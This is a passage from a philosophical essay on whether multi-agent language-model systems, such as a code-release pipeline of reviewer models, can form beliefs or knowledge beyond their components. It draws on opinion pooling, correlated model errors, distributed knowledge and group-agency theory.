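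The premise-based coordinator is an example, because B can stop the release by changing only its verdict on p, even if no reviewer changes its verdict on release. List compares this with the common view that a person's brain state determines her beliefs, although no simple rule matches beliefs to brain states. He concludes that a group agent's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions but are not reducible to them.

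The conclusion seems too strong for the release system. The coordinator's script is a rule that turns six verdicts, three on p and three on q, into a decision, so anyone with the verdicts and the script can predict the decision perfectly. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a general objection of this kind. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that a group must often believe what few of its members believe and that the group's beliefs often depend on members' attitudes to other propositions, but denies that irreducibility follows.

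Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that a group's intentions can't all be both rational and derived by a rule from its members' attitudes. List and Pettit give up the rule, but Flanagan would rather give up full rationality, because of how we find out what a group intends. A person can tell us what she intends without knowing which processes in her brain produced the intention. A group can't give first-person testimony, so Flanagan thinks we can identify its intention only through the rule that determined it, such as a vote. On this view, the conflict between rationality and the rule shows that group agency is not wholly rational.

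An AI system complicates Flanagan's argument in two ways. First, if the coordinator is a language model, it will answer in the first person when someone asks whether the system considers the change fit. But that answer comes from one component describing a tally, and it is only as good as the component's access to the tally, so it probably isn't the kind of testimony Flanagan has in mind. Second, and more seriously, a coordinator could use one extra round of messages to hold what Flanagan calls a "straw vote", in which the members see that their majorities conflict and vote on which judgment to revise. Flanagan thinks this would presumably give a rational result, but says that courts don't do it. The system's outcome would be rational and also follow from a rule, at least when the vote has a winner. It may not have one, because majority preferences among three options (give up p, give up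 q, or accept release) can form a cycle.

Holistic supervenience is also open to some doubt. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) suggests that systematic feedback between the group and its members' behaviour may be enough to explain a group's rationality. In software, a shared log might provide this feedback by changing what the reviewers see next time. The system's position would then depend partly on its history, which a list of the reviewers' current verdicts would leave out.

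These objections leave only a fairly modest claim, which is that we can't find out a rational group's view on a question by asking its members about that question alone. This is also true of the output of a ten-line script that combines members' answers, so it can't be enough to show that the group is a believer in addition to its members.

### Combining probabilities

To try to avoid the dilemma, the reviewers could report probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the coordinator could combine the probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) surveys the ways of doing this. The simplest is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the reviewers' probabilities for each event, with weights that add up to one. If every reviewer's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, the average is coherent too, so the inconsistency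 that arose with yes-or-no answers disappears.

Linear pooling is also the only method that meets two natural conditions when there are more than two possible cases. Unanimity preservation means that if all members have the same probabilities, the group has them too. Eventwise independence, the counterpart of propositionwise supervenience, means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Under this second condition, each model needs the same weight on every question, even if a company would like to trust one model about tests and another about permissions. Otherwise, the group's probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose model 1 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to a fault in the code, a fault in the permissions and no fault, while model 2 gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the coordinator takes the first number from model 1, the second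 from model 2 and the 0.2 that both give to no fault, the total is 1.4.

Averaging can also link two claims that every member treats as independent. Suppose model 1 gives p and q a probability of 0.9 each, model 2 gives them 0.1 each, and both treat the truth of one as having no bearing on the other. Model 1's probability for "p and q" is then 0.81 and model 2's is 0.01, which average to 0.41. If the pooled opinion also treated p and q as independent, this figure would be 0.25, because each claim has an average probability of 0.5. The pooled opinion instead treats p (a passed test) as evidence for q (authorisation), so someone who adopted it and then learned that p was true would raise the probability of q from 0.5 to 0.82.

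Neither model would reason like that, but an outsider might. If a user thinks one of the two models is right but has no idea which, a passed test is evidence for model 1, and model 1 also gives a high probability that the change is authorised, so 0.41 is the correct figure for that user. Dietrich and List also think that preserving independence matters where it reflects the causal structure of the situation, and much less where it is an accident of the numbers. Their related paper, *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014), extends the premise-based approach to probabilities by pooling opinions on basic events first and letting the results constrain the others. Here, that fixes p and q at 0.5 each but allows "p and q" any value from 0 to 0.5, so the coordinator would also have to assume independence to get 0.25.

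Another problem is that the result depends on whether the coordinator averages the models' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Let h be the proposition that the change is sound, and e the proposition that a trial run finishes without errors. Model 1 gives h a probability of 0.8, and gives e a probability of 0.9 if h is true and 0.1 if h is false. Model 2 gives h a probability of 0.2, and gives e a probability of 0.5 either way. After a clean run, model 1 raises its probability for h to 0.97, model 2 stays at 0.2, and the average is 0.59. But if the coordinator averages the models' joint probabilities for h and e before the run and then updates on the result, it gets 0.66. The results differ because updating the pooled probabilities gives more weight to model 1, which gave a clean run a higher probability, whereas averaging afterwards gives both models equal weight.

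Geometric pooling avoids this. The coordinator lists the four possible cases, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to one.

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| h and e | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.375 |
| h, not e | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| e, not h | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| neither | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

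After a clean run only the two cases with e remain, and h has 0.375 of their total 0.5, which gives it a probability of 0.75. If the models update first and the coordinator then pools 0.97 and 0.2 geometrically, the answer is again 0.75. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) calls this agreement between the two orders external Bayesianity. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), geometric pooling has this property whenever the weights add up to one, and it is the only method that does among those where the pooled value for each case depends only on that case and the members' probabilities for it.

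In exchange, geometric pooling gives up eventwise independence. In the example, the pooled probability of h before the run is 0.5. Suppose model 2 adopts model 1's view that a sound change has a 0.9 probability of a clean run, and changes nothing else. The models' probabilities for h are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the pooled probability rises to 0.53. The group has become more confident that the change is sound, although no member has. Also, if any model gives a case a probability of zero, the pooled probability of that case is zero, whatever probabilities the other models give it.

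Geometric pooling keeps p and q independent in the earlier example, where it gives 0.25 for each of the four cases, but Dietrich and List report that it doesn't preserve independence in general. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) mentions another objection, based on accuracy, but also notes that geometric pooling gives a coherent result even if the members' own probabilities are incoherent, whereas linear pooling usually doesn't. This advantage could matter for language models.

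The choice of pooling rule also depends on where the opinions come from. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when members rely on shared information, and multiplying the probabilities without taking a root when each member has private information. If two reviewers start from even odds, run separate tests and each reach 0.8, multiplying and rescaling their probabilities gives 0.94, which makes sense because they have two separate pieces of evidence. If they both ran the same test, the group should stay at 0.8.

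### When models make the same mistakes

Voting also depends on separate evidence. If three reviewers are each right about p 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, and two of the reviewers are redundant. The majority can even do worse than a single reviewer. If each pair of reviewers is wrong together on a separate 5 per cent of changes, and there are no other errors, each reviewer is still right 90 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 85 per cent of the time.

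Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer on average 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42 per cent on the larger. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so combining the best models from three companies may not give three independent answers.

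In a system where one model judges the others, a judge that shares a wrong answer with the model it assesses will mark that answer as correct. The same study found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

Random choice is a weak baseline for these percentages, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people also choose them. Models can also have a high rate of agreement on errors while making few joint errors. Suppose two models answer 100 questions, are both wrong on two of them with the same answer, and on 18 others only one of them is wrong. Their rate of agreement on joint errors is 100 per cent, although they fail together on only two questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that also counts the cases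 where only one model is wrong, which would be 10 per cent for this pair. This kind of measure is more useful for the release system, because two reviewers who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always agree.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Shared errors probably don't fully explain this gap, because weak models can outvote a strong one, and the best model can be identified only after the answers are marked. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, which the benchmark's developers take to mean that the collective in some sense "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one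 would be right on almost 99 per cent of questions with four options.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models confidently made some of the same errors. One comparison had only 12 shared errors, and the evidence that the overlap exceeded chance was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest similar training data, common misconceptions or faults in the questions as possible causes.

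Shared errors weaken one reason for ascribing beliefs to an ensemble, though they don't show that it has none, since believers can be wrong. If an ensemble were reliably right where its members were not, we might need to mention the ensemble's own view to explain its success. But if its members mostly succeed and fail together, we can explain the result nearly as well by citing any one of them. Models that agree because of similar training will also seldom produce the discursive dilemma, so an ensemble of near-copies may look like a single rational mind simply because its members give the same answers.

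### Belief or statistic

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give several reasons to combine opinions. A policymaker may need a summary of what experts think, or a person may want to revise her own opinion in light of theirs. A board may need a view to act on, and a court may want to know whether the board, as an agent, is liable for what it did. Elkin and Pettigrew find no method that suits every purpose. In the first two cases, the combined opinion is for the person who asked for it, and the experts may never have met.

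An ensemble is usually in the same position. List describes an aggregate attitude as primarily a summary, used mainly by whoever ascribes it. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which the members adopt as their own opinion, from a compromise, which they use only when speaking or acting for the group. A, B and C do neither, because they submit their verdicts and never learn the result. A developer who counted the verdicts in a spreadsheet might come to believe that the change was fit for release, but the reviewers themselves would be no different.

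Making the output coherent doesn't turn it into a belief either. List's example is a prediction market, where people trade bets that pay one dollar if an event happens. If a bet on p costs 60 cents and a bet on "not p" costs 30, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting a dollar. Traders who notice this will push the prices up until they total a dollar. This makes the market's probabilities coherent, but List regards the coherence as a by-product of the traders' incentives, and no trader needs to hold those probabilities.

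The coordinator's tally is a slightly better candidate for belief than a spreadsheet or a market price, because it leads directly to a release. But if the coordinator uses the tally once and deletes it, the tally has little else in common with belief. The system doesn't combine it with other information to draw new conclusions, and wouldn't correct it if the change turned out to be faulty. A company could have the system store the verdict, rely on it in later decisions and withdraw it after a complaint. The stored verdict might then be a state of the system as an agent, and the case for calling it a belief would rest on how the system uses it. Without such a use, an ensemble's output is a statistic, and a user who preferred the conclusion-based rule would get the opposite result from the same three reviewers.

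## Can a system know what none of its components knows?

A coordinator that counts verdicts can use only the answers its reviewers already have. But two reviewers may each hold half of the evidence for an answer that neither has reached. Suppose a code change is meant to fix a fault that stops users from logging in. Reviewer A has run the tests and knows that the change passes them, but hasn't read what they check. Reviewer B hasn't seen the results, but has read the tests and knows that one of them reproduces the login fault, so that if the change passes, it fixes the fault. Both reviewers would be unsure whether the change fixes the fault, and so would a coordinator that averaged their probabilities, even though the two facts together settle the question.

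Computer scientists call this distributed knowledge. The standard account is *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990). Halpern and Moses wanted to make sense of how engineers talk about networks. An engineer might say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses gave such statements an exact meaning and defined several ways in which a group can know something. They later wrote a textbook on the subject, *Reasoning About Knowledge*, with Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi.

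### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

The definitions use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For Halpern and Moses, each world is a moment in some possible run of the system. At each moment a component has a "view", which depends only on its starting state and what it has observed since. A component knows a proposition if the proposition is true in every world where the component has the same view as it does now. These worlds always include the actual one, so whatever a component knows is true.

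The login example needs only four worlds.

| World | p: passes its tests | r: fixes the fault | Open for A? | Open for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes |

Neither A nor B knows r, because A can't rule out world 2 and B can't rule out world 4. A group has distributed knowledge of a proposition if the proposition is true in every world that no member can rule out. World 1 is the only world that neither A nor B can rule out, and r is true there, so they have distributed knowledge of r. Equivalently, someone who knew everything that A and B know would know r.

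Messages can turn distributed knowledge into stronger kinds. The next table shows what happens if A sends B the test result, B replies that the fault is fixed, and A confirms the reply.

| State of the group | What it requires | When the group reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge of r | the members' knowledge, taken together, settles r | at the start |
| Someone knows r | at least one member knows r | when A's result reaches B |
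| Everyone knows r | each member knows r | when B's reply reaches A |
| Everyone knows that everyone knows r | each member knows that each member knows r | when A's confirmation reaches B |
| Common knowledge of r | "everyone knows" holds at every level, without end | never, if messages can get lost |

Each state in the table implies all the states above it. Some tasks require a stronger state than others, which Halpern and Moses illustrate with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both already know that at least one child is muddy, but unless their father says so, neither will ever be able to answer yes. If he announces it to them together, both say no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons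 that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes at once. She couldn't reason this way before the announcement, because if Bob had seen no mud, he wouldn't have known that anyone was muddy.

The father could not have helped by telling each child privately. The children's ability to answer therefore depends on a difference in group knowledge, and an observer who recorded only whether each child knew that someone was muddy would miss it. This is a good reason to have terms for what groups know, but it doesn't show that the group is an additional knower, because common knowledge is defined only in terms of what Alice and Bob know about the mud and about each other.

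### The two generals

The coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray, shows how hard it is to achieve common knowledge. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or captured.

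Suppose General 1 proposes an attack time to General 2. As with any exchange over an unreliable link, whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived. The messenger in the story gets through every time, but the generals still can't attack.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough to coordinate an attack. With no messages delivered, General 2 doesn't know of any plan, so there can be no joint attack. Suppose that k delivered messages aren't enough, but that k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two generals always attack together or not at all, the receiver must attack even if the last message never comes. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

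According to *Common knowledge revisited*, any correct protocol for the generals must make the attack common knowledge at the moment they attack. But *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that if messages aren't guaranteed to arrive, the delivery of a message can never become common knowledge. The generals therefore can't be sure of attacking together, however clever they are, so better models wouldn't solve the problem. For the same reason, servers that must switch to a new data format together can't be sure of doing so by exchanging messages that may get lost.

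In practice, engineers usually rely on something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses define weaker forms that many real systems can attain. These are enough for actions that happen within a fixed time of each other, or that all happen eventually. A central coordinator also reduces the need for common knowledge. In the release system, only the coordinator deploys anything, so it is enough for the coordinator to know that the change is fit.

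A shared memory could remove the problem. If what every processor knows depends only on the contents of one common memory, then all the states in the table coincide, and any distributed knowledge in the group is also common knowledge. Giving a network of agents a shared pool of messages doesn't guarantee this, because language models don't automatically take in everything they can access. If C posts a failing test, B's view doesn't change until B reads the post, and even then C may not be able to tell that B has read it.

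### When components disagree

Two components can easily have contradictory beliefs, though they can't know contradictory things, since whatever they know is true. If the definition of distributed knowledge is applied to contradictory beliefs, the system counts as believing every proposition, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

The obvious definition of distributed belief takes a member's worlds to be those compatible with what it believes, and again keeps only the worlds open for every member. The group distributedly believes whatever is true in all the remaining worlds. *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion* uses this definition, and assumes that each member is consistent but that their pooled beliefs may not be. In the release case, A believes that the user authorised the change (q) and B believes that the user didn't. No world is compatible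 with both beliefs, so none remain, and the condition for distributed belief holds trivially for every proposition. The release system would distributedly believe both that the change is authorised and that it isn't, along with every other proposition.

The usual remedy is to rank the members or the propositions and favor the higher-ranked one. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) merges the members' initial lists of beliefs and gives each resulting group belief a strength, which is the amount of information one could remove from the merged list before the group could no longer deduce that belief. A conclusion that needs both A's information and B's would therefore be weaker than one the group could still deduce after losing either.

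Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2026), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, avoid an explicit ranking by looking at where beliefs come from. In their "group justified perspective" model, an agent believes what it last saw unless it has evidence of a change. To find what a group distributedly believes, they pool the members' observations instead of their beliefs, and take each variable's value from the member who saw it most recently.

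| Time | Actual values | Who sees what | What the group distributedly believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x = 1, y = 2 | agent 1 sees both | x = 1, y = 2 |
| 1 | x = 3, y = 4 | agent 2 sees y | x = 1, y = 4 |
| 2 | x = 5, y = 6 | agent 3 sees x | x = 5, y = 4 |

At the end the group distributedly believes that x is 5 and y is 4. No agent has seen both values, so none of them holds this belief alone. The belief is also partly false, because y has changed to 6 without any agent seeing it. But it can't be inconsistent, since each variable gets only one value. To guarantee consistency, Hu and colleagues give up the principle that a group distributedly believes whatever any part of it does. Agent 1 still believes that y is 2, but the group doesn't.

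The same approach allows common belief without common knowledge. For example, two agents take turns looking at a number in a box. The first sees a 2, a hidden third party lowers the number to 1, and then the second sees the 1. Each agent knows the other has looked. They never see the number at the same time, so they can't have common knowledge of it, and they disagree about what it is. But both believe it is less than 3, both believe the other believes this, and so on without end.

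This model handles outdated information well. If A read the user's permissions in the morning and B read them after the user had narrowed them, the group should go with B. But in the model, every observation is correct when it is made, so two agents who look at the same thing at the same time can't disagree about it. The reviewers in the release system do disagree in this way. A and B may have read the same instruction at the same moment and understood it differently, so knowing who looked last won't show which of them the group should follow.

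### Is distributed knowledge a mental state?

Computer science thus already has categories that apply to a group but not to its individual members. This does not settle whether they are categories of mental state. Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge is what an imagined agent would know if its view combined the views of all the members. It therefore obeys the same logical laws as individual knowledge. But the definition does not require that this agent exist or that the members have any connection. A and B would still have distributed knowledge of r if they worked for different companies and never exchanged a message.

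On most accounts of belief, this isn't enough for a mental state. Before A and B communicate, neither has an internal representation of r, neither is disposed to act as though r were true, and r plays no part in what the system does. The intentional stance gives the same result. An observer who assumed that the system believed r and wanted users to be able to log in would wrongly expect it to recommend the change as a fix.

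A defender could reply that the possible-worlds definition has the same fault when we apply it to one component. Under that definition, a component knows everything that follows from its view, even if it never works it out, so a program that has the rules of chess and the position on the board "knows" the best move. *Common knowledge revisited* notes a related worry, that agents who gain common knowledge must each come to know infinitely many new facts, which is possible only in this idealised sense because no machine could store them all. Halpern and Moses don't claim more than this. They think there is no single correct account of what it is for a processor to know something, and that for some purposes it may be better to count only what appears in its database.

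The reply shows that "knows" in this theory is a technical term at every level, not that distributed knowledge is a mental state. The chess program also still differs from the two reviewers, because it has a process that could, with enough time, get from the rules to the move, while A and B have no such process until somebody connects them.

Distributed knowledge is better understood as a limit on what a system could find out by communicating. Halpern and Moses give the example of deadlock, in which two programs each wait for a file that the other holds. Each program knows only what it is waiting for, so the deadlock is distributed knowledge. A detection program can collect these facts and infer that neither program will proceed. Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a company knew something that its employees knew only collectively. For an AI system, the practical question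 is whether its components actually work out what they jointly know.

### How well groups of models pool what they know

The psychologists Stasser and Titus studied this in people in 1985, using a design now known as the hidden profile. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the private facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of language models.

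In one task, four community leaders have to decide where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, and that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each leader has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
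- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. They vote, discuss the question over several rounds, and vote again.

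Across 15 models, agents chose the right answer 30.1 per cent of the time after group discussion, while single agents given all the facts from the start were right 80.7 per cent of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 per cent, but reached 98.1 per cent when it had all the facts. Larger models, and models that reasoned better alone, weren't reliably better in groups.

Part of this gap is by design. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually got right with all the facts and usually got wrong with only their own share. Low scores before discussion are therefore expected, and it is more informative that discussion helped so little.

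People also find these tasks hard, though they seem to gain more from talking. Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat.

| Share of correct votes | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third for GPT-4.1, though three tasks are too few for a firm comparison.

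The agents might have failed either because they didn't mention their private facts or because they couldn't reason from them. To find out which, Li and colleagues took 18 tasks and added all of each agent's information to its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The models could reason from the facts once they had them, but had failed to share them. Weaker models tended to agree early on the answer that the shared facts favoured, while the best ones recognised new information from another agent and requested more.

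Simple remedies had limited effects. On three tasks, an instruction to share all information brought GPT-4.1's score to 46.7 per cent. Its score fell from 23.3 per cent after 15 rounds of discussion to 13.3 per cent after 20. Discussion improved results by 35 percentage points for groups of three agents, but by less than one point for groups of seven. The prompt may also have made the problem worse by telling agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent can share a private fact in that space, but the limit probably encourages it to state its preference and stop.

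Instructing one of four agents to dissent helped some models and harmed others. GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 88.9 to 30.6. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using a simulated hiring panel. The panel's members hold different favourable findings about two candidates and only have to count them.

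A short protocol worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. On the 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 3.7 to 80 per cent and Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3 to 72.7 per cent, although nobody had told the agents that they held different facts. The models and their distributed knowledge were the same with and without the protocol, so to predict whether such a system will act on what its members jointly know, we need to look at how they communicate as well as what they know.

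### Newer models and shared records

The gap persists in a newer model than those Li and colleagues tested. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents were right on 43.1 per cent of HiddenBench tasks after speaking in fixed turns, compared with 95.4 per cent when every agent had all the facts.

Babu and colleagues then added a controller to manage the discussion. After each message, the agents report how probable they think each answer is, and the controller estimates how much they disagree and whether the message contained anything new. It then picks an agent and asks it to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply an unmentioned fact, or, if it has said little, share its evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every task right with a controller that followed simple fixed rules. Removing the requests to quieter agents hurt performance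 most, on average across models. Asking for an unmentioned fact implies that there is one, so this success doesn't mean that the agents learned to notice for themselves what others might know.

A group can answer correctly without recovering everything its members jointly know. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts of medical and disaster cases among several agents, and planted false information both in one agent's notes and in the record that all of them shared. After the discussion, they checked the group's answer and how accurately the group could reconstruct the shared record. Averaged over seven models, groups answered 64.7 per cent of questions correctly but scored only 43.1 per cent on the record. GPT-5 answered 86.2 per cent of one set of medical questions correctly but scored 33.2 per cent on the record. Even when all the information was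 reliable, dividing it among GPT-4o agents lowered the score for the record by about 34 per cent, while accuracy fell by only 7 to 12 per cent.

Groups could answer correctly from a record with false entries because many questions didn't depend on those entries. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but the record still contained false information, and asked for a broader assessment of the patient. In 43 cases, the resulting plan conflicted with one based on the correct facts.

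The release system could fail in the same way. Suppose its shared log contains a false entry that the user has authorised changes to the billing code, and B's and C's own notes, if combined, would show the error. The system may correctly release a dozen changes to other code, then release one to the billing code because of the entry, even though its components had distributed knowledge of the truth throughout. A functionalist would have more reason to identify the system's belief about the billing code with the entry than with that distributed knowledge.

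## When is the whole a believer in its own right?

A false entry in a shared log can guide what a system releases, which is part of what a belief would do. A wrong address in a delivery firm's database likewise guides the firm's vans, but nobody thinks the database believes the address. If anything believes it, the firm does. So whether the log entry is a belief depends on whether the release system, like the firm, can have beliefs.

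Philosophers discuss this question about firms, courts and states under the name of group agency, the idea that an organised collective can be an agent in its own right. If the release system were such an agent, the log entry could be one of its own attitudes, and the system could believe things that none of its models believed.

### What an agent needs

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It must also be able to act on its environment on the basis of both, like a person who goes to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there. List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* introduces the idea with a simple robot that moves around a table and sets fallen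 cylinders upright.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen describes three standards of rationality that List and Pettit also expect an agent to meet. Its beliefs should fit the facts, so it has to look for evidence and respond when its surroundings change. Its attitudes should be consistent with one another. It should also act on its beliefs and goals, which in a group requires somebody who can act on the group's behalf. No agent meets these standards all the time, but if a system hardly ever met them, we couldn't work out what it believed.

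List thinks some collectives really are agents, because we can't explain their behaviour otherwise. Economists treat a firm as an agent that seeks profit, and theorists of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. In List's view, if we can't explain what something does without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, as we do with gravity. The argument doesn't cover all the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing, or workers who go on strike together, because the agents are still the workers. But a group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply about its aims, as long as we need to ascribe agency to the whole to explain what it does.

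Deborah Tollefsen applies Dennett's intentional stance to organisations. On this view, if we can reliably explain and predict what an organisation does by treating it as a believer, then it really has beliefs, and anyone who looks only at the individuals in it will miss real patterns in its behaviour. Tollefsen suggests that the stance works because people who deliberate for an organisation take up its point of view and set their own aside.

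List, by contrast, treats successful interpretation only as evidence that a system meets the three conditions. The two views will usually agree about firms, but they could disagree about a system whose chatbot talks fluently about the company's goals when nothing else in the system represents them. List's view is more useful to an engineer who can open the system's files, because it gives her specific conditions to check.

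The chatbot is an example of a pretender, which looks like a group agent but isn't one. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. These suggest two ways to expose a pretender. An investigator can change the circumstances and see whether the group finds another way to the same end. People in a park who all run to one shelter when it rains may look like a team, but if the shelter is locked, each will look for cover separately. The investigator can also check whether the rest of the group acts on what its spokesperson says. The company's system has a voice but lacks commitment if the chatbot tells customers "we consider version 11 unsafe" while the deployment agents go on installing version 11.

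### Three ways to build the release system

The table applies the conditions to the three designs. Suppose that in the network, A, B and C share a list of standing tasks and a log of which changes are fit for release and what the user has authorised.

| | Ensemble that votes | Pipeline with a coordinator | Network with a shared log |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that represent | a tally, deleted after use | reports in the coordinator's context | log entries |
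| States that motivate | a line in a script | the coordinator's instructions | the list of standing tasks |
| Capacity to act on both | releases or blocks the change once | can order new tests or a repair | any agent can release, repair or withdraw |
| Fit with the facts | no check after the vote | checks until the task ends | depends on what agents post |
| Consistency | depends on the voting rule | the coordinator compares the reports | depends on how agents handle conflicting entries |

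The ensemble barely qualifies. Its script releases a change that has both majorities, and we could call this a goal, much as we could say a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. But after acting on the vote, the ensemble does nothing more about the change, whereas List and Pettit's robot keeps checking the table for fallen cylinders. So the ensemble fails the test of purposive flexibility, even with a voting rule that avoids the inconsistency in the impossibility theorem.

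The pipeline meets every condition fairly well. If the tests fail, the coordinator can send the change back for repair, have A run the tests again, and ask B whether the repaired version is still within the user's permissions. But it is the coordinator that keeps track of the goal, compares the reports and chooses what to do, so we can't yet tell whether the agent is the pipeline or the coordinator.

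The network has the best claim to goals and actions that belong to no single component, but the weakest claim to rationality. If A posts that a change is fit and B posts that it isn't, no agent is responsible for noticing the conflict. Even a consistent log may lack facts that individual agents have, since the agents in Li and colleagues' experiments often failed to share theirs. A designer could require any agent that adds an entry to search for conflicting ones and mark them as disputed, and could forbid all agents from acting on disputed entries. Unless rules like these enable the network to correct its own mistakes, the log is more like a noticeboard, and the network has little claim to a view of its own.

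### Replacing one component at a time

An engineer can test whether a view belongs to the whole system or to one component by replacing the components one at a time. She swaps A for a fresh instance with the same weights and instructions but none of A's context, and checks whether the system still acts on the view that the change is fit. Then she restores A and does the same with B, C and the coordinator.

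In the ensemble, she can replace any reviewer after the vote without affecting the release. If she replaces the coordinator before it acts, the tally is lost and the system has to vote again. In the pipeline, she can also replace reviewers once they have reported, but a new coordinator starts with no view of the change unless the old one left notes. In the network, she can replace any single agent and the system will still treat the change as fit, as long as the newcomer reads the log. The maintenance service that records which software versions are fit to run passes the same test, even if its agents change every hour.

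If the system passes this test, its view doesn't depend on what any one component has in its context. If it fails, the view may still have been the system's own. If a surgeon could replace part of a woman's brain with a blank copy, she might lose some of her beliefs, but those beliefs belonged to her, not to that part of her brain. Similarly, if the system loses its view when the coordinator is replaced, we know only that the view depended on the coordinator.

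The test also can't show that the view is a belief. A company's phone number survives the replacement of any employee, but that doesn't make it a belief. The test is informative only for a system that already meets the conditions for being an agent. It also helps to try a replacement with different weights, because the meaning of the log may depend on which model reads it. A new model might take "fit for release" to mean only that the tests passed.

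### A belief that nobody is reading

Between tasks, a given log entry may not be in the context of any agent in the network. If the entry is a belief of the system, the system believes something at those times that no component is considering. People also keep their beliefs while asleep, but we usually assume that these are stored in their brains. Two well-known works from the 1990s give reasons to think that beliefs can be stored elsewhere.

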